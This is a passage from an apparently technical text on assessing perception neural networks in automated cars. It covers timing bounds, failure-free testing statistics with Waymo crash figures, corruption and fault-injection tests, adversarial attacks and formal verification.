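Suppose the network needs at most 67 milliseconds per image and shares a processor with radar processing (5 milliseconds every 20) and brake control (4 milliseconds every 50). The longest response time is then $67 + 5 \times 5 + 2 \times 4 = 100$ milliseconds, which just meets the camera's limit. If the network needs 68 milliseconds, radar processing and brake control each run once more before it finishes, and the response time rises to 110 milliseconds, so an error of one millisecond in the worst-case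 execution time (WCET) makes the answer ten milliseconds late.

### Proved bounds and measured bounds

Engineers can obtain a WCET by static analysis or by measurement. Static analysis combines a model of the program with a model of the processor and calculates a time that no run can exceed. Measurement means running the program many times and recording the longest run. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, give the generally accepted order of the results:

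$$\text{WCET}_{\text{observed}} \le \text{WCET}_{\text{real}} < \text{WCET}_{\text{static}}$$

The longest possible running time is usually unknown and may be impossible to determine. Testing may never trigger the slowest case, so engineers who rely on measurement add a safety factor or use extreme-value statistics to estimate how much slower a run could be than the slowest ones observed. A static bound, calculated from the code and a model of the processor, can also be wrong, for example because the processor manual lists an incorrect delay. A simpler model gives a bound that is easier to trust but higher, and on modern processors the bound can be far above any observed time. A team that has to plan for three times the usual running time must buy a faster processor or use a smaller network.

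Burns and Littlewood propose combining the two methods. One channel runs the full software, with measured execution times. A second channel runs only the critical functions, on simpler hardware, and comes with a proof that it never misses a deadline. The system is late only if both channels miss the same deadline. If the first channel misses a deadline once in 10,000 hours, and the proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the system's rate is at most $10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$ per hour. They argue that these two figures can be multiplied, unlike the failure rates of two similar programs, because whether the proof is sound does not depend on when the first channel fails. The calculation assumes that the deadlines are short enough. It also requires a second channel simple enough to analyse, such as a basic radar brake. A neural network on a graphics processor is currently too complex.

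### Why neural networks make both harder

Most networks run on a graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of calculations at once. Static timing guarantees for GPU software are still an open problem, according to *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation* (Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange, 2025). Manufacturers keep the internal design of their GPUs secret, so analysts lack the hardware model they need to calculate these guarantees. Jeanmougin and colleagues instead used a simulated GPU and calculated upper bounds on the running times of benchmark programs in 583 runs. The bounds were quite tight, averaging 8% to 29% above the simulated times, depending on the settings, and at most 72% above.

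They derived this bound by assuming that memory accesses never delay one another, an assumption they call "very strong". In their simulator, programs ran 2.3 times as fast on average under this assumption, so a bound without it would have to be much higher. Memory delays are worse on real chips for cars and medical devices, because the GPU often shares its memory with the ordinary processor (CPU) and everything running on it.

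Running time can also depend on the input. A GPU processes threads in groups, usually of 32, and when the threads in a group take different branches of a program, it runs the branches one after the other. Jeanmougin and colleagues had to take the path through each program from a simulation, because no method exists for finding the slowest path. The core of a typical image network does the same arithmetic for every image, but the amount of work in the later steps varies. A crowded crossing produces more candidate detections to sort and track than an empty road, so the software may be slowest where the most people are at risk.

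Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, lowered the worst-case completion time of GPU tasks by up to 32.8% compared with earlier methods by controlling how the parts of a task depend on one another and overlap. But *DARIS* (2025) notes that approaches based on worst-case predictions often waste capacity or produce overly pessimistic estimates. Its own scheduler, which runs several networks on one GPU, is designed for soft deadlines.

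Measurement has the opposite weakness, since it can miss rare delays. Sinha and colleagues timed five image networks for 50,000 runs each while other programs kept the CPU busy, with one CPU core reserved for the program that starts each GPU run. One network had a median time of 0.83 milliseconds but a jitter of 98 milliseconds, because of a rare stall on the CPU side. In the detector, a delay that long would take up nearly the whole interval between two images. A safety factor of ten on the median would not have covered it. Extreme-value statistics might also have failed, since a stall has a different cause from the small variations in the rest of the data. At ten images a second, 50,000 runs cover less than an hour and a half of driving, so a test of this length could miss even rarer stalls.

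*Autonomy Today* (Liu, Wagle and colleagues, 2024) describes a delay of this type that made an automated car stall and switch to its backup module while the Chinese company WeRide was testing it. The car's CPU normally takes about 30 microseconds to start a job on the GPU, but sometimes it took about 2 milliseconds. Two milliseconds is a small part of a 570-millisecond budget, but such a car can run tens to hundreds of networks that wait for one another's results. Liu and colleagues traced the delay to a standard Linux library that NVIDIA's GPU software relies on. The library had a flaw in a lock, a mechanism that stops programs from changing the same data at once. In artificial tests, they made jobs wait over 100 milliseconds, or forever. Lock-related delays also occurred on QNX, a safety-certified operating system.

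### An accuracy test that misses the problem

In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) tested whether a network can become dangerously slow without becoming less accurate. He ran the same image classifier, MobileNetV2, on the GPU and on the CPU of one small NVIDIA board, using the same 500 images. The time budget was 100 milliseconds per image, a plausible figure for a medical device that works ten times a second. He then gave the board other work to do and ran ten trials of 500 images at each load level. The combined load consisted of 75% CPU use, half-full memory, four Bluetooth connections and disk writes.

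| Load on the board | Mean time, CPU path | 99th percentile, CPU path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU 25% | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU 50% | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| CPU 75% | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU 100% | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |
| Combined | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The GPU path stayed at about 10.6 milliseconds throughout. Swami also checked whether load changed the network's class probabilities. In 107,500 runs, none changed by more than 0.025, half of his tolerance, and on the CPU path they didn't change at all. Both paths would therefore have passed an accuracy test at every level of load.

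At 25% load, the mean response time is a third of the time budget, but at least one answer in a hundred is late. At ten images a second, that is about one late answer every ten seconds. Under the combined load, the mean response time exceeds the budget.

The experiment, reported in a single-author preprint, ran a general-purpose classifier on a development board, so it provides little evidence about any actual medical device. It also can't show that the GPU's isolation caused the difference between the two paths, because they used different software and numerical precision, and Swami timed image preparation only on the GPU path. These problems don't affect the main finding, which depends only on the CPU path, where the same program gave the same answers up to seven times more slowly.

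The steady GPU result calls for more caution because Swami reports 99th percentiles, which can't reveal a stall as rare as the one Sinha and colleagues recorded. His proposed acceptance test has the same gap. It requires stable outputs and a 99th percentile within the budget, which still allows 360 late answers an hour at ten images a second.

### Scoring accuracy and delay together

Researchers in computer vision had long reported accuracy and speed as separate figures. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, combined them in one score for object detection. Their benchmark plays a video in real time, and at each moment it compares the true scene with the latest answer that the detector has finished:

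$$L_{\text{streaming}} = L\left(\{(y_i,\ \hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)})\}_{i=1}^{T}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true scene at time $t_i$, $\hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)}$ is the last output completed before $t_i$, and $L$ is any ordinary measure of accuracy. A slow detector scores worse because a pedestrian has moved by the time it reports their position.

Li and colleagues tested object detectors on street videos with 30 images a second. They scored them by average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding objects, locating them accurately and raising few false alarms. An accurate detector that needed 700 milliseconds per image scored 38.0 without time pressure and 6.2 with it. A car at 50 km/h travels almost ten metres in that time. Under the same time pressure, a small detector that kept up with the video scored 6.0, and a medium-sized one that took 57 milliseconds per image scored highest,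 at 12.0.

The detector's score rose to 13.0 when the processor briefly sat idle and waited for the next image instead of starting on one that was about to go out of date. Predicting where each object would be by the time the answer came out, and using a slower but more accurate version of the detector, raised the score to 17.8. Unlimited GPUs, in simulation, raised it only to 20.3. The absolute figures come from a 2017 graphics card, and newer hardware would improve them.

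Later work moved the prediction into the network. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) describes StreamYOLO, a detector trained to report where objects will be in the next image. It has to finish before that image arrives. *DaDe* (2022) warns that such a system can collapse if it finishes late, because it can predict only one step ahead. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) reports that the best balance of speed and accuracy depends on the scene, and presents a method that adjusts the balance while the system runs. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the benchmark to 3D detection and adds random delays.

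The streaming score is a better guide to a detector's usefulness in traffic than accuracy alone, but it is still an average, so one 98-millisecond stall in an hour of video would hardly change it, even if the stall came just as a child ran into the road.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to give the network hardware that nothing else can use. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) split the GPU of a small NVIDIA board, the Jetson Orin Nano, in half. The highest rate at which MobileNetV2 met all its deadlines fell from 134 images a second on the whole GPU to 79 on one half, and for the largest network it fell from 33 to 18. Both reduced rates are enough for a camera that takes ten images a second. However, the halves still shared memory, and when both were busy the board reached its power limit and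 cut its clock speed to about half, so inferences still missed their deadlines. On a larger board with power to spare, late answers almost disappeared.

Swami ran up to four networks at the same time on a similar board and saw no slowdown. This is compatible with Martín and colleagues' result because Swami's main network, at ten images a second, used only about a tenth of the GPU's time, whereas they ran theirs at the highest rate it could sustain.

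Sinha and colleagues had the GPU check for new images and start the work itself, without the CPU. In a camera-to-screen test, the longest delay fell from 18.8 to 13.4 milliseconds and the jitter from 4.8 to 0.7. But designers have to fix the GPU's clock speed, memory layout and share of processing units in advance, and the method doesn't control competition for the GPU's cache or memory. NVIDIA made these measurements on its own software and chips.

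A smaller network needs less computation but misses more objects. In Li and colleagues' tests, the small detector that kept up with the video scored 18.1 on large objects and 0.0 on small ones, such as a pedestrian far down the road.

Early-exit networks are meant to avoid this trade-off. They have extra outputs partway through, so they can answer after a few layers when an image is easy. This lowers the average time but not the worst case, because a difficult image still goes through every layer. To meet a hard deadline, the network has to stop when the time is up and return its best answer so far, as "anytime" algorithms do. It will tend to run out of time on difficult images, such as one of a half-hidden person at dusk.

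None of these remedies rules out a late answer, so a system also needs a deadline watchdog. The software must reset this timer in every cycle, and if it doesn't, the timer triggers a fallback such as slowing the car. The watchdog has to run on separate hardware, or the stall that delays the network may delay it too. It also has to go off before the time budget runs out, because the fallback takes time. But if it reacts to every late image, it may go off far too often. On Swami's CPU path at 25% load, it would go off at least 360 times an hour. Designers can have it wait for several late images in a row, but at 50 km/h the car travels another 1.39 metres for each extra image.

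### What timing tests should include

Attackers can also craft inputs that slow a network down without necessarily changing its answer. Such inputs might create many false candidates for later steps to sort, or keep an early-exit network's confidence too low for it to stop early. A robustness test that checks only the label would miss the delay.

A useful timing test therefore has to measure the time from the sensor to the brakes, on the hardware that will go into the car, with all other software running. It should run until the chip is hot and near its power limit. The test images should include crowded scenes and others chosen because they are slow to process. Engineers need to repeat the test after every software update, including updates to the operating system and its libraries, since the fault in the WeRide car was in a library, not a network.

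The results should include the longest response time, the number of late answers and the longest run of late answers. A result with no late answers applies only to the period tested. Martín and colleagues accepted a processing rate as stable after three batches of 1,000 images without a late answer, which at ten images a second is five minutes of driving.

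## What failure-free operation can prove

Operation without failures is evidence that a system's failure rate is low. A longer record supports a lower rate, but no record is long enough to support a rate of zero. Road testing alone can confirm some of the targets discussed earlier, but others would take thousands of years to confirm.

### The rule of three

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses each pedestrian with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in earlier encounters. It then gets through $n$ encounters without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester wants a detector that only just exceeds the permitted $p$ to have at most a small chance $\alpha$ of passing:

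$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln\alpha}{p}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln\alpha$ is about 3, so the tester needs about $3/p$ encounters without a miss. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about $4.6/p$.

The detector is allowed to miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss. If a car encounters a pedestrian in its path once every 100 hours, that means 30 million hours of driving, or a year's use of 75,000 cars driven 400 hours each. The cameras would record about 12 million images of those pedestrians, but these don't count as 12 million independent tests because errors tend to cluster in images of the same pedestrian.

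"95% confidence" means that a detector that misses exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of passing, not that a detector that passes has a 95% probability of meeting its target. To be likely to pass, a detector has to be much better than the target. One that is ten times better passes 74% of the time, and one that is a hundred times better passes 97% of the time. The tester can also allow a few misses by running a longer test, with about 474,000 encounters if one miss is allowed or 630,000 if two are. The tester has to choose the number of allowed misses beforehand, since extending a test only after a miss gives bad detectors a second chance.

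The encounters also have to occur in the same proportions as in real use. Testing only by day, for example, provides no evidence about performance at dusk. If a tenth of encounters happen at dusk, a representative sample contains 30,000 dusk encounters, which on their own support a limit of only 1 miss in 10,000.

Tests may also not be independent. If pedestrians cross in groups of ten and the detector sees either everyone in a group or no one, 300,000 pedestrians count as only 30,000 independent tests. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) mentions a belief among researchers that dependence between tests matters little when failures are rare or absent, but calls for more study. Memory or tool use can also make one result depend on the last, so *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of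 Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) limits its statistical method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. A tracker that carries information from image to image has the same problem.

Finally, a detector can overlook a person without the car's log showing a failure, for example when the driver brakes in time to prevent an accident. Testers need a second source, such as people who label the recordings, to know that a record is free of misses.

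### Aviation targets and the record of past bugs

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure with ten copies running at once, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

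Developers usually have more evidence than the final test, because they have found and fixed bugs along the way. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this history and extends it to predict the failure rate of the corrected program. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed to reach that rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

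Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why testing software and fixing its faults improves reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and removes less risk. In one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

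### How far a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked in 1993 what a failure-free record implies about the next stretch of operation. Littlewood summarises their answer: after $t_0$ hours without failure, a system has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another $t_0$ hours. One way to derive this is to start with no view about the failure rate and treat every value as equally plausible. After $t_0$ clean hours, low rates have become more plausible than high ones, and averaging over them gives

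$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has a 99% chance of running another 100 hours without failure, but only an even chance of running another 10,000. Even if the 75,000 cars in the example above completed their year without missing anyone, they would have only an even chance of doing so again the next year.

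Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure calculation to automated cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so automated cars would have to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

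Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving, because a car only slightly safer than a human driver will kill people during the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite the RAND figure of about 5 billion miles to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, during which it would be expected to cause about 43 deaths.

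### Adding what the assessor already believes

These calculations leave out everything the engineers knew before the test, which Bayesian inference includes. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and these probabilities together are called the prior. After the test, the assessor multiplies each probability by the chance of getting the observed record at that rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

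Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10 million and assigns the remaining 10% to a rate just above the permitted 1 in 100,000. The detector then completes 75,500 encounters without a miss. The chance of this happening is 99% at the lower miss rate and 47% at the higher one. The assessor's confidence in the lower rate rises from 90% to 95% after a quarter of the encounters that the rule of three requires.

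Real priors cover a range of failure rates, and few assessors could say how probable each rate is. Many choose a standard curve for convenience, which adds unjustified assumptions. Zhao, Banks and colleagues warn that this can make the result dangerously optimistic, because a record with few or no failures contains too little information to correct a bad prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the detector misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 10 million". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues prove that, for a failure-free record, this is a prior like the one in the example. It puts all of the assessor's confidence on the goal itself, with nothing on better rates. All of the doubt lies just beyond the permitted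 limit, where a clean record does least to rule out a bad detector. The number of failure-free tests is then approximately

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Here $p$ is the permitted rate, $\epsilon$ is the engineering goal, $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the system meets the goal, and $c$ is the confidence required after the test. The table applies the formula to the detector and to a car that must match human drivers' death rate. In both cases, the goal is a hundredth of the permitted rate and the required confidence is 95%.

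| Prior confidence in the goal | Pedestrian encounters without a miss | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75,000 | 69 million |
| 50% | 297,000 | 273 million |
| 10% | 519,000 | 476 million |
| Rule of three, no prior | 300,000 | 275 million |

An assessor who starts with less than about 50% confidence needs more testing than under the rule of three, while one who starts with 95% needs none. The argument over safety then depends on the source of the prior rather than the test record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults over long use. That may work for a simple radar brake with a long history. Neural networks have little such history, so a prior of 90% would be hard to defend for the detector on its own.

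Under these beliefs, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of reliability better than the engineering goal. The method also becomes much stricter once failures occur. With 43 deaths and 90% prior confidence, it requires 79 billion miles to support the same claim that the RAND calculation supports with 5 billion.

### Miles that are not alike

All of these methods treat the car as a black box and every mile as the same. Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that this can make even the conservative version optimistic. He instead estimates a separate accident rate for each operating condition and how often the car meets that condition, then combines the two.

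In one deliberately artificial example, a fleet drives 500 miles through five conditions without an accident, and a black-box assessor concludes that the cars are safer than expected. But the fleet drove 127 of those miles in the most dangerous condition, which the assessor had expected to make up about a tenth of driving. Popov's model raises that condition's estimated share of driving to 23%. The accident-free miles also lower the estimated accident rate in that condition, from 6.6 to 4.7 per thousand miles, but not by enough to offset the larger share. By Popov's figures, the expected accident rate over all conditions rises from about 2.3 to 2.45 per thousand miles.

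The result depends on the test miles reflecting future use. If the company had deliberately sent its cars into difficult conditions, the extra miles there would not be evidence of where customers drive, and the assessor should not change the expected share of driving in each condition. Popov's model also needs a prior for each condition. In a lecture on risk prediction, Strigini (2021) makes the related point that models built up from a system's details are useful for design but less trustworthy for prediction, because they need accurate knowledge of too many things.

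Popov is still right that a black-box estimate cannot show that the mix of conditions has changed. For the pedestrian detector, testers could at least count encounters separately for daylight, dusk, rain and glare, then weight the results by a separate estimate of how often each condition occurs. Each condition would then have a much smaller sample, and the dusk example above shows how little can be concluded from a tenth of the data.

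### Where testing is enough

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers give up too readily on quantifying software reliability. For software that acts on separate demands, 4.61 million successful tests support a failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence, and an automated test system can run that many. Littlewood reports that the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was tested on about 46,000 demands after the station was licensed, the number needed to support a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence.

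Some programs are small enough to test completely. Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, estimated that a 32-core computer could test a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags within a day, trying all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs. The rules that check whether a detected pedestrian is in mid-air might also be small enough if engineers limit the precision of their inputs, but the neural network has far too many possible input images to test them all.

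Ashmore also thinks that a figure accurate to within a factor of ten is worth having. He describes a fault tree in which a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part can cause the accident alone. The mechanical part fails with probability $10^{-2}$ and the third part with probability $10^{-5}$. If analysts assume that the program almost never fails, they will spend their effort on the third part. But if the program fails with probability $10^{-2}$ and independently of the mechanical part, both fail together with probability $10^{-4}$, which makes them the larger risk.

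He accepts that software in continuous operation is harder to test, since showing that it meets a limit of one failure in a million hours requires 4.61 million hours of testing. The detector falls between the two cases. Its demands are separate events, so testers could simulate encounters, or replay recorded ones much faster than cars produce them. They would then have to show that the simulations or recordings match real use.

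### What the robotaxi miles support

Robotaxi companies now have enough driverless miles to try these calculations on real data. Waymo (2026) published a comparison with human drivers that covers more than 220 million miles in five areas through March 2026. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer causing any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, regardless of who was at fault.

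The crash counts matter more than the percentages. Waymo's online dashboard lists the 94% reduction as 47 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 50 for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives 45 instead of 47, which also implies about 3 for Waymo. It gives the other two differences as 306 and 707 crashes. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from these and, for deaths, from the national rate in the RAND study.

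| Outcome | Human drivers: one per | Clean miles needed to show parity | Waymo, 220 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 256,000 miles | 770,000 | about 155 crashes, 862 expected of humans |
| Airbag deployment | 590,000 miles | 1.8 million | about 67 crashes, 373 expected |
| Serious injury or death | 4.4 million miles | 13 million | about 3 crashes, 50 expected |
| Death | 92 million miles | 275 million | 2.4 deaths expected |

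The claims about injuries are well supported. Even for serious crashes, the difference between the 3 that occurred and the 50 expected of human drivers is unlikely to be due to chance. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 84% at 95% confidence.

The same miles are too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about 2.4 deaths over this distance, with a 9% chance of none. So even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the usual 95% confidence level. With one death, reaching that level would take about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a rough benchmark because it includes rural roads and motorways, while Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's serious-crash figure includes fatal crashes, but it could fall sharply without any fall in deaths.

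Some cities also contribute little of the total mileage. Atlanta accounts for 5.4 million miles. At the average rate for all five areas, human drivers would have about one serious crash over that distance, so a record of none there would be unremarkable.

Quartz reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, close to the 92% reduction in an earlier comparison that Waymo published over 56.7 million miles. These results are good evidence about the whole car in those cities, but they don't give the detector's miss rate, because a car can avoid a pedestrian by driving slowly or with the help of another sensor. They also don't apply to a camera-based braking system in a different car.

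Tesla has a much smaller sample of robotaxi miles. At the rates in the table, human drivers would have about four injury crashes in an illustrative one million miles. A million miles without an injury crash would therefore show parity on injuries of any kind, though a single injury crash would raise the requirement to 1.2 million. A million miles without a serious-injury crash would be almost no evidence of parity on serious injuries, because human drivers would have an 80% chance of the same result. If safety monitors were in the cars, the record would measure the combined safety of the car and the monitor.

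### When the software changes

The calculations so far assume that the system doesn't change during or after the test. Waymo's 220 million miles accumulated over years, and cars like these receive software updates in that time. The record is therefore an average over several versions, and the version now on the road has driven only some of the miles.

Littlewood objects to relying on the record of earlier versions because a bad fix can do unlimited harm. A record of 300,000 encounters without a miss bounds the miss rate of the network that produced it. If engineers retrain that network to recognise people in wheelchairs, it may get worse at recognising children, and the old record cannot rule this out. He conservatively advises treating corrected software as a new program and restarting the count from zero.

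A large fleet can drive enough miles to support some claims in a practical amount of time. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so a new version could collect the 13 million failure-free miles needed for the claim about serious injuries in a little over three weeks. The 275 million needed for the claim about deaths would take about 16 months, during which the company couldn't change anything that affects safety.

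Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an old version an assessor can reuse for a new one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to show parity with human drivers if the assessor was already 90% confident that the system met its engineering goal. The number of additional miles the new version needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

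| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles. The last row exceeds the 69 million miles needed to assess the old version from scratch because the assessor had strong grounds to believe that the old version met its goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. Beyond a certain point, more miles by the old version increase the number the new one needs. They make it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally good, but they can't reduce the doubt about whether the update made things worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

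Companies therefore need good reasons to trust an update. The strongest is that the change can't affect the function in question, for example because it alters the navigation screen and leaves the network, its processor and its timing untouched. An unchanged safety system, such as a separate radar brake, can also help if it prevents most accidents whatever the network does. Engineers can also run the new network on every recorded encounter and check that it still finds everyone the old one found. This works fairly well for a detector, which only interprets images, but less well for software that steers or brakes, because once the car acts differently, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Replay also can't reveal mistakes in situations that the fleet never recorded.

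The rule of three also applies when a company cites its history of harmless updates as evidence. The company would need about 300 consecutive updates without a harmful one to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 updates make the car less safe. Each of those updates would need enough miles of its own to show that it was harmless.

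## How robustness tests work

In a robustness test, engineers deliberately change a system's input or surroundings and check whether its output is still correct. They can create conditions such as low sun or a broken camera, while a test fleet has to wait for them to occur. But because the tester chooses how often each condition occurs, the results show how well the system handles that condition, not how often it will fail on the road. The change can be natural, such as fog, an equipment fault, or the most damaging change an adversary could find. For small enough networks, engineers can sometimes prove that no such adversarial change would make the output wrong.

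### Fog, blur, glare and noise

A corruption test needs a set of labelled images and software that degrades them, for example with fog, motion blur, glare or sensor noise at several strengths. The network labels every degraded image, and the tester tabulates its accuracy for each type and strength of degradation. Researchers often condense the table into a ratio, accuracy on the degraded images divided by accuracy on the originals.

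That ratio can stay close to 1 even when the detector has become much more dangerous. If it finds 99% of pedestrians in clear images and 98% in fog, the ratio is 0.99, but it misses twice as many people in fog. For a braking system, the number of misses in each condition is more useful than the ratio.

The degraded images also have to resemble real ones. Real fog reduces contrast more at greater distances. In the standard optical model, an object at distance $d$ keeps a fraction $e^{-\beta d}$ of its contrast. If visibility is 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre, so a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 55% of their contrast and one 60 metres away keeps 17%. A filter that whitens the whole image evenly reduces contrast by the same proportion for both, so if testers set it to match the near pedestrian, the far one is much too easy to see.

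Glare is also hard to imitate because it lasts. The detector in Yang and Wang's simulator missed a pedestrian in 12 successive images. A test that degrades still images one at a time can't reveal such a run of misses, so testers have to degrade whole sequences or, as Yang and Wang did, simulate them.

Testers also have to decide how strong the changes should be. Hu and colleagues use only changes too mild to affect people. This limit doesn't require the network to outperform people, but a driverless car still has to respond sensibly in fog too thick for anyone to see through. A corruption test also covers only the conditions that testers choose, and they must weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use to estimate how the network will perform on the road.

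### Broken sensors and corrupted memory

In fault injection, testers run a working system through ordinary, unaltered scenarios and trigger faults from a list, such as a camera that stops sending images, a flipped bit in memory, or an error from another program that the system relies on. They trigger the faults one at a time or at random, and record whether the system still acts correctly, switches to a safe fallback, responds late or fails dangerously. They then calculate the share of faults that lead to each result.

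A camera that freezes and keeps sending its last image is harder to detect than one that goes black, because the images still arrive on time and don't trigger a deadline watchdog. If that image shows an empty road, the network keeps reporting an empty road. Testers will find this failure only if they include a frozen camera in their list of faults and run the scenario long enough for a pedestrian to appear.

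The effect of a memory fault depends on which bit it hits. Networks often store each weight as a 32-bit number. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last bit changes it by 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. A network with 10 million weights has 320 million bits, and testing each one on 1,000 images would take 320 billion runs, so testers pick bits at random. By the rule of three, if 3,000 random flips cause no dangerous failure, fewer than 1 in 1,000 flips are dangerous, at 95% confidence.

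This figure assumes that a fault has already happened. To get a failure rate per hour, engineers also need to know how often bits flip on that chip, which they have to learn from the hardware. The test covers two faults at once only if someone injects them together, and the number of possible pairs is very large.

### Changes chosen by an adversary

A worst-case test takes an image, its correct label and a limit on how much the image may change, for example that no pixel may become more than two of its 256 levels brighter or darker. An algorithm called an attack then looks for the permitted change that does the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods for robustness, write this as

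$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \gamma} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change and $\gamma$ the limit. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. If the network mislabels the resulting image, that image is an adversarial example. Running the attack on a whole test set gives the network's adversarial accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly.

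Adversarial accuracy is an upper limit on true worst-case performance. If attacks succeed on 40% of the images, adversarial accuracy is 60%, but a better attack might have broken some of the remaining images too. The loss has many separate peaks, and an attack that climbs one may not reach the highest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning (2025)* describes this problem as nonconvex for most modern networks. Testers therefore use several attacks. PRBench, for example, uses four.

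*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide to the field, lists three versions of the worst-case question: whether a damaging change exists within the limit, how large the limit can be before one exists, and which permitted change raises the loss most. None of them addresses how likely the change is. For SMIRK's camera, each of 360,960 pixels could take five values under the two-level limit, so the number of permitted variants has about 252,000 digits. An attack can find a failure among them within a few steps, even if random sensor noise would almost never produce it.

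Zhao therefore links worst-case robustness mainly to security, where an attacker is looking for the failure. Even then, the test may not match the threat. A person in the street can't adjust every pixel by two levels, but they could wear a printed pattern that changes a few thousand pixels by a large amount, which a test limited to two levels per pixel doesn't cover.

### Proving that no change works

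Formal verification answers the first of Zhao's three questions with a proof. A verification program takes the network's weights, an image, a limit on how much the image may change, and a property to check, such as "the score for *pedestrian* stays the highest". It returns a proof that the property holds for every permitted change, a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time or memory.

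A program can find a proof by carrying ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a neuron subtracts the second from the first, its output must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. The program does this layer by layer up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for *pedestrian* is above the highest possible score for everything else, the proof is complete.

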